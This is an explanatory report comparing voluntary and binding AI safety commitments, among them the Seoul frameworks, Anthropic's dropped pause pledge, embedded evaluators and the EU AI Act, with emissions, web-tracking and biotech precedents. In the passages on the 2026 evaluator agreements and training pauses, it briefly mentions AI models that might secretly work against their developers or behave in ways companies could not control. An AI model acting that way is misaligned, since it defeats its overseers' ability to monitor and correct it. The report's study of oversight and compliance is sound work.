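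A company could keep its promises and still score low. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

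The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety commitments, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Coordination may have helped the members, but four leading developers founded the forum and might have scored well without it.

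These scores are now out of date. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, though this did not undo the companies' promises. AI models mostly answered questions in 2023, but they now carry out long tasks on their own. The companies' relative standing has changed too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety in general, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first on assessing risks. Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had fallen from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

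### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more demanding promises to the British and South Korean governments. The companies included the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). As written, the promise could cost a company far more than labelling images, because it might have to give up its best product.

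The companies also promised to publish their plans, known as safety frameworks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that appears to date from around the deadline, shows that ten of the original 16 had done so, though xAI had published only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework. Of the four companies that joined later, only Magic, an American start-up, had published one.

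The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, and none of the three Chinese companies had one. This was a poor result for the easiest part of the promise, since publishing a document takes little work and is easy to check.

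The frameworks that did appear committed companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

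It is also often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to pay outsiders to check. Anthropic had already published a review of its own first year under its framework. Its policy page lists the lapses, which include tests completed three days late and some that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities (Anthropic 2026). The company judged that none had created more than a minimal risk. These are small failings, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, but it was reviewing its own compliance.

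The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is the hardest to check. Each company decides what counts as an intolerable risk, tests its own models and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. So a company that wanted to release a model could usually interpret its framework to allow it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

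Anthropic's policy had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause originally applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

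On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It kept the safeguards it already had, and still promised to maintain them for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. But stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would adopt them if its rivals did, or if it had a clear lead. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it called nonbinding.

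Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- It often could not tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, which made it difficult to persuade rivals or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
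- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Competition was also a reason. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A further reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

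Critics objected less to the reasoning than to what Anthropic had let people believe. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and wrote the post, conceded that readers could easily have got that impression, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had criticised the launch of ChatGPT plugins, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

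Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei took a step in that direction later that year when he called for binding legislation.

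The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore the pledge.

The old policy did lead Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these and other safeguards in May 2025 to comply with the policy, and says their cost was reasonable. So it kept the part of the policy that it could carry out alone and dropped the part that might have lost it its place among the leading developers. It dropped that part before reaching the higher levels, so nobody knows whether it would have paused if the pledge had still applied.

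Anthropic could drop the pledge without a penalty, so this episode, like the end of isolation, is weak evidence about laws. Anthropic's explanation fits the view that the pledge failed because no rule bound both Anthropic and its rivals. But a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would have given the same explanation.

### Restraint and new promises after the 2026 incidents

Some companies made real sacrifices in 2026 by pausing training, though no law required it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused again in September, this time for its most capable models. However, each company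 acted alone and decided for itself when to resume.

The companies also made new promises that September. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, matched Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI had already described its use of independent assessors a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But testers usually examine a finished model, while these embedded evaluators could watch a company train one, talk to its staff and look into decisions it would otherwise keep private.

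The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but was not seeking approval over whole reports.

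Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

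OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They gave the evaluators more access than outsiders usually get, including unreleased models and training data, but much less than an employee has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details:

- A team of six from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.
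- METR will look for bad behaviour in one large training run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. It cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models and help OpenAI's researchers monitor and fix training runs.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Zvi Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree with him. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed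 this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three had a grievance against the company, but readers can check their conclusion against the published terms, which fall far short of the pledge.

OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the one-page accord on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft, Palantir and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'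 accord*.

The accord was as vague as the promises of 2023. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it named no common auditor and set no testing method. The signatories made it slightly more specific on 3 December, when they met White House officials and agreed on some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. In early December it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

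Even a company that keeps these promises may not learn whether its models are safe. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, as saying that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so they have little power to insist on better terms.

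### What the kept promises had in common

Companies mostly kept promises when doing so was easy, visible to outsiders or close to what they already did. They described their models, joined forums and, in most cases, published a safety framework. They did worse when a promise required expensive work that outsiders could not see, or could have made them give up a product. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, and OpenAI gave its first embedded evaluators far less access than Altman had promised.

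Cost and visibility are hard to separate in these cases. Protecting model weights, for example, is both expensive and secret. But a company has strong reasons to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable property, so the low scores for that promise may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Some companies also broke a promise that was cheap and visible. Companies such as Mistral and Zhipu missed the public deadline for the Seoul frameworks and went on selling their models, perhaps because few of their customers cared.

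The training pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that companies sometimes make large sacrifices without a law requiring them. The pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which firms hold back once the danger to their own business is great enough. But they are hard to interpret, because the prospect of a law may have contributed to them. The companies had just suffered embarrassing failures, their own systems were behaving in ways they could not control, and they had reason to fear that governments would step in if they carried on.

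Companies did not abandon every restraint as soon as they could, which weakens the strongest form of the usefulness argument, but only slightly, because most of the promises they kept hardly reduced what their products could do. The record also does not prove that coordination is useless without penalties, because most of these promises gave a company no way to find out whether its rivals were keeping theirs, and several important competitors had not signed. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was not among the Seoul signatories, and Microsoft did not join the 2026 accord.

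The accord's deadlines will be a weak test, because hiring an auditor costs little and outsiders can easily check whether a company has done it. A more informative test would be an auditor objecting to a profitable model just before its release, so that the company had to decide whether to delay it while its rivals carried on.

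## Technology norms that began as voluntary and became law

In car emissions, web tracking and genetic research, companies or researchers first promised to accept a restraint, and governments later required something similar. Comparing the voluntary period with the legal one comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement than comparing AI isolation with AI laws, because the industry and the restraint stay roughly the same. But prices, technology and public opinion also changed between the periods, so better results under a law are not always due to the law.

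### Car emissions in Europe

In March 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same average by 2009. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, the limits applied to ACEA's members collectively. A company could therefore do little and hope that others would make up the difference.

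The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the results, in grams per kilometre:

| Association | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (target: 140 by 2008) | 169.2 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| JAMA (target: 140 by 2009) | 179.6 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
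| KAMA (target: 140 by 2009) | 184.2 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA made nearly three-quarters of its promised cut and missed its target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came within 3 grams of theirs, helped by a recession that changed which cars people bought. A 2002 Swiss agreement set a target of 6.4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres for new cars in 2008, but they used 7.14, according to Transport & Environment's *Swiss car agreement fails CO2*. The promises may have reduced emissions, but nobody can say how far emissions would have fallen without them.

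ACEA's progress had almost stopped by the middle of the decade, and in February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure of the promise inspired the binding targets. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) is milder in tone, noting that carmakers had made progress towards 140 grams but that Europe would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures.

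The regulation set an average target of 130 grams for new cars sold in the EU, phased in from 2012 and fully in force from 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, with a higher limit for makers of heavier cars, so no manufacturer could rely on its rivals to cut emissions any longer. It also fined manufacturers that missed their targets. At the full rate, the fine was €95 per car for each gram above the target, so a company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would pay €475 million.

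Official emissions then fell faster. The average for all new cars in the EU had dropped by about 1.9 grams a year between 2000 and 2007. Between 2009 and 2015 it dropped by more than 4 grams a year, from 145.7 to about 120, according to the European Environment Agency.

The fall had already sped up before the law took effect. Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The European Commission also cites the recession and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. Because of these other causes, the law's effect cannot be measured from the averages alone.

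The official figures also overstate the law's effect, because they come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared them with drivers' actual fuel use. Its 2016 update of *From Laboratory to Road* found that cars sold in 2001 emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars sold in 2015 about 42% more. Official emissions fell by about 30% over those years, but on these figures emissions on the road fell by only about 8%.

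Carmakers widened the gap between test and on-road CO2 emissions largely by legal means. The loose test procedure let them prepare a car with low-resistance tyres and a fully charged battery. The gap grew fastest after 2007, when binding targets and CO2-based taxes made a low test result more valuable. Companies obeyed the rule as written, but much of its intended benefit never arrived. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.

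A later tightening of the limit gives better evidence that the law mattered. Once manufacturers had met the 130-gram target, they largely stopped improving, and the official average rose from about 118 grams in 2016 to 122 in 2019. A 95-gram limit began to apply in 2020, and the average fell to about 108 grams that year as the share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars roughly tripled. The law did not produce the whole fall, because some governments subsidised such cars heavily in 2020. Part of the fall also appeared only in test results, because plug-in hybrids emit far more on the road than in tests. But subsidies alone do not explain why manufacturers waited to cut emissions until the year when they would otherwise have faced substantial fines.

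### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Advertisers track people across websites with cookies (small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser) and tracking pixels (invisible images that signal a visit). Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent sites a request to stop tracking the user.

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, promised at a White House event to honour the Do Not Track browser setting. Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and other companies that together delivered nearly 90% of the advertising based on people's browsing agreed to comply, according to Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012). At a hearing in April 2013, Senator Jay Rockefeller reminded the industry that it was supposed to have done so by the end of 2012 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Hearing 113-550*, 2013).

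Most of the online advertising industry never honoured Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group writing the technical standard in September 2013, according to the National Law Review. Yahoo later stopped honouring the signal, and Google and Facebook did not honour it either, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Update Yahoo Ditches Do Not Track White House Releases Privacy Report*. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, eventually ended the project because too few companies had adopted the signal, according to its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*.

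California's Do Not Track law only required sites to disclose whether they complied with the signal. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues) attributes Do Not Track's low adoption to sites having no duty to obey it.

Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, a yes-or-no signal that a browser sends to every site. But the California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses above certain thresholds to treat Global Privacy Control as an instruction to stop selling or sharing the visitor's personal information. The thresholds include annual revenue of $25 million and handling the data of 100,000 Californians.

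#### How many sites comply

An early test, in August 2022, found that only 12% of sites complied with the signal. Hausladen and colleagues then visited more than 11,000 sites three times with the signal switched on, and checked whether each site recorded the visitor as having opted out. They found full compliance at 44% of relevant sites in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. The rise since 2022 may be smaller than it looks, because the sites in the earlier test were chosen differently. The later figures also cover only the sites that recorded opt-outs in a standard format, about a third of those that sold or shared data.

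The rate had hardly changed by August 2025, when about 47% of sites with such a format recorded the opt-out (Aziz and Wilson, 2026, *One String to Rule Them All*).

Some of the failures were accidents, so a low compliance rate does not always mean that companies chose to break the law for money. Raptive, a company that manages advertising for many publishers, had put the code that checks for the signal in the wrong file, so it ran too late on a visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the error when Hausladen and colleagues reported it. That repair alone would have raised the April 2024 compliance rate on one of the standard formats from 15% to 36%.

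#### The two signals on the same sites

Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) provide the best comparison in *PrivAudit*. In mid-2025 they visited 915 sites from California, first with no privacy setting, then with Do Not Track, then with Global Privacy Control. Because they tested both signals on the same sites in the same period, changes in technology or public opinion cannot explain the difference in results. They had also identified which sites the California law covered.

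They counted targeting cookies, which advertisers use to follow people. The table shows how far each signal reduced them:

| Cookies and sites | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting cookies set by outside companies, on sites the law covers | 8% | 41% |
| Targeting cookies set by outside companies, on exempt sites | 23% | 34% |
| All targeting cookies, on sites the law covers | 34% | 55% |
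| All targeting cookies, on exempt sites | 44% | 56% |

If the legal duty makes a difference, Global Privacy Control should outperform Do Not Track by more on sites covered by the duty than on exempt sites. For third-party cookies, its advantage was 33 percentage points on covered sites and 11 on exempt ones, which gives a rough estimate of 22 points for the effect of being covered. The same calculation for all targeting cookies gives only 9 points.

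Both estimates are uncertain, because the exempt sites include charities and government agencies, which differ from large companies in many ways. The estimates may also be too low, because the law seems to influence exempt sites too. About 2% of exempt sites' privacy policies include a promise to honour Do Not Track, but 13% include one to honour Global Privacy Control. On covered sites, the
figures are about 2% and 29%.

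A written promise to honour the signal was no guarantee. Dawoud and colleagues looked at 110 covered sites that made the promise and still set some targeting cookies with the signal on. At 39% of them the number of such cookies did not fall at all. (This leaves out sites that removed every targeting cookie, so the failure rate among all sites making the promise is lower.)

#### What happens after a site records the opt-out

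A site can record an opt-out correctly and still pass data to advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of advertisers never received either of the industry's standard messages about a visitor's choice. When the researchers opted out by various methods, around 60% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the continued data sharing is lawful, because a site may keep sending data to contractors that promise not to use it for their own purposes. Those contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell which transfers break the law.

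In April 2026, a harsher audit by the firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites with the opt-out signal on. It reported that Google still tracked the visitor in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies are needed for operational purposes. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray has an interest in finding violations, since it sells its tool to lawyers who sue over them. But the academic studies also found a lot of tracking after an opt-out.

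California has penalized some companies under its Consumer Privacy Act. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022, partly for ignoring the Global Privacy Control signal, and the health website Healthline later paid $1.55 million. Disney paid $2.75 million, which webXray called the largest settlement under the act. That is about a quarter of an hour of Disney's revenue, which exceeds $90 billion a year. In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that ignore the signal, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* (2025).

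The law has therefore achieved much more than the promise did, but settlements are small and cases are few, so the expected penalty for any one site is low. webXray estimates that fining every site in its audit that broke the rules would cost the industry billions of dollars. The law already allows penalties large enough to matter, but a site that breaks the rules is unlikely to be caught and punished.

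As with cars, some companies follow the wording of the rules while undermining their purpose. Since January 2026, sites have had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal. The web designer Jason Grigsby complains that many do this so confusingly that he wonders whether it is deliberate (Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*).

Obeying the signal has also cost sites fairly little so far, because only people who find a browser or an extension that supports it can send it. In September 2025 California's legislature passed a bill requiring every browser to offer such a signal, according to Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025). If many more people switch it on, sites will lose more advertising income by complying, and their behaviour will be better evidence of whether the law can withstand commercial pressure.

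### Genetic engineering and made-to-order DNA

Voluntary restraint worked much better among the first genetic engineers. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour-causing viruses. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

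The moratorium lasted only until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. Private companies without NIH funding had no legal duty to comply, though several said they did so voluntarily. Congress considered bills to cover these companies in 1977 but passed none. A few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone there.

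In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Italy and Israel without the approval his university required. He lost research grants as a result.

We can learn little from this history about the effect of enforcement, because scientists held back before anyone could punish them. It shows that voluntary restraint can succeed, but the pause was short, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of the scientists depended on the same public funders and were not yet selling anything. They could also expect the restrictions to loosen if the dangers turned out to be small, and NIH did begin to relax its guidelines in 1978. An AI company that keeps a profitable product off the market for years has none of these advantages.

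A customer could buy pieces of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA to order, so in 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders and customers. A supplier that skips screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

Governments have moved slowly from advice towards requirements. In 2010, the US government published voluntary guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. Like the NIH guidelines, it made compliance a condition of public funding, so it did not cover purely private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

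At the start of 2026, suppliers in the United States and the EU still had no general legal duty to screen. The European Commission had proposed one in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require screening in the United States regardless of the customer. If such laws pass, the large suppliers that already screen will have little to change, so we will learn more from how the laws affect suppliers that had chosen not to screen.

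### A voluntary code without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution and safety, but the association did not punish those that ignored them.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the figures on toxic releases that American factories must report by law and adjusting for each factory's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Pollution fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested that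 they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the sake of their reputation and then do nothing. Their study compared members with non-members, so it would miss any improvement the programme prompted among non-members. The public reporting law could also have led both groups to improve, which would explain why the whole industry did.

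The finding is relevant to joint AI promises that carry no penalties, such as the White House commitments. Signing one is weak evidence that a company will behave better than non-signers, and the companies with the worst reputations may gain the most from signing.

### Which norms become law

Governments choose which voluntary promises to turn into law, and that choice can distort any comparison between the promises and the laws. If legislators mostly enact what companies can already afford, companies will obey the laws even if enforcement adds little. Promises that would have been expensive to enforce may never become law, so the comparison would omit them.

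The European car regulation partly fits this pattern. In 2012 only the cleanest 65% of a manufacturer's new cars had to meet the limit on average. According to the European Commission, the industry as a whole had already met that requirement in 2009, the year the regulation passed. Lawmakers had also relaxed the original aim, which was to reach 120 grams by 2012.

The full limit of 130 grams in 2015 was more demanding. If average emissions had kept falling after 2007 at the pace of the previous seven years, they would have been about 143 grams by then. The next limit, 95 grams, was even further from what manufacturers had been doing on their own. Selection can explain why they met the first step so easily, but not why the number of electric cars jumped in 2020.

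Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Governments often legislate because a voluntary promise has failed, as they did with car emissions and, after Do Not Track, with web tracking. Such laws apply to companies that have already shown reluctance, so those companies' compliance records may make enforcement look weaker than it would be elsewhere. But a government that steps in when progress is unusually slow may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. ACEA's average fell by only 1 gram between 2004 and 2006, and somewhat faster progress was likely after that with or without a law.

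Two kinds of evidence are less exposed to these problems. The first compares companies that a law covers with companies it exempts at the same time, as in the test of the two privacy signals. The second comes from laws that grow stricter over time, because they eventually require more than companies had already chosen to do. Most leading AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a law that requires publication has not yet reached that point.

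## Compliance with binding AI rules so far

Binding AI rules have so far produced many documents, a few clear changes in what companies do, and very little evidence about whether anyone is safer. Compliance on paper, changed behaviour and reduced harm are separate outcomes. If a law requires employers to test their hiring software for bias, an employer complies on paper by publishing a test result. It changes its behaviour if it then repairs or drops biased software that it would otherwise have used. Harm falls only if fewer applicants are unfairly rejected, which won't happen if equally biased managers replace the software.

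Compliance can rise while harm stays the same. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies learn to satisfy a rule's categories while the harm moves to places regulators watch less closely. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but Europe's car emissions fit its argument: they fell much faster in laboratory tests than on the road.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

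The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises them. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, keep technical documentation, and tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

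In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, and a provider that stays outside the Code has to show in some other way that it complies.

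Signing the Code is only formal compliance, and it probably required little change from most signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but later signed the Code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. If Mistral has since written one, the law may have led it to do so after its voluntary promise had failed to.

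For the first year, the European Commission could not fine providers for ignoring these duties. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and depended on companies' goodwill to see their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesman then said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if it needed it, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access before those powers began. The approaching powers may have encouraged the offer, though Anthropic was also under public pressure.

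#### A year of duties without penalties

The training-data summaries show how companies treated a legal duty that nobody could yet punish them for ignoring. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the Commission's template. Of the five summaries they could find and grade, four passed, including those for small open models from Hugging Face and a Swiss research group. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

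WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers have until August 2027 to publish training data summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. That extension does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, or the many models the leading companies have released since.

The small teams showed that a summary takes little work to write. Publishing one may still hurt a company, because it can help copyright holders to sue and rivals to copy the company's choice of data. Blankvoort and colleagues say that developers became more secretive about data for both reasons. The earlier record on voluntary promises suggested that companies keep those that are visible and take little effort. The missing summaries suggest that the harm a company risks by disclosing information matters more than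 the work of writing the document.

Rich companies ignored the law while the expected penalty was close to zero. Both the usefulness argument and the view that enforcement makes the difference predict this, so it is weak evidence for either. What the companies do now that the Commission can fine them will be much better evidence, because only the penalty has changed.

### The first requests for information

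Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission must run evaluations and proceedings, including how providers give access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

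The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August. That date comes from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, gives the date as 29 August, but that cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests for information that week. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September.

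Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. A second set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

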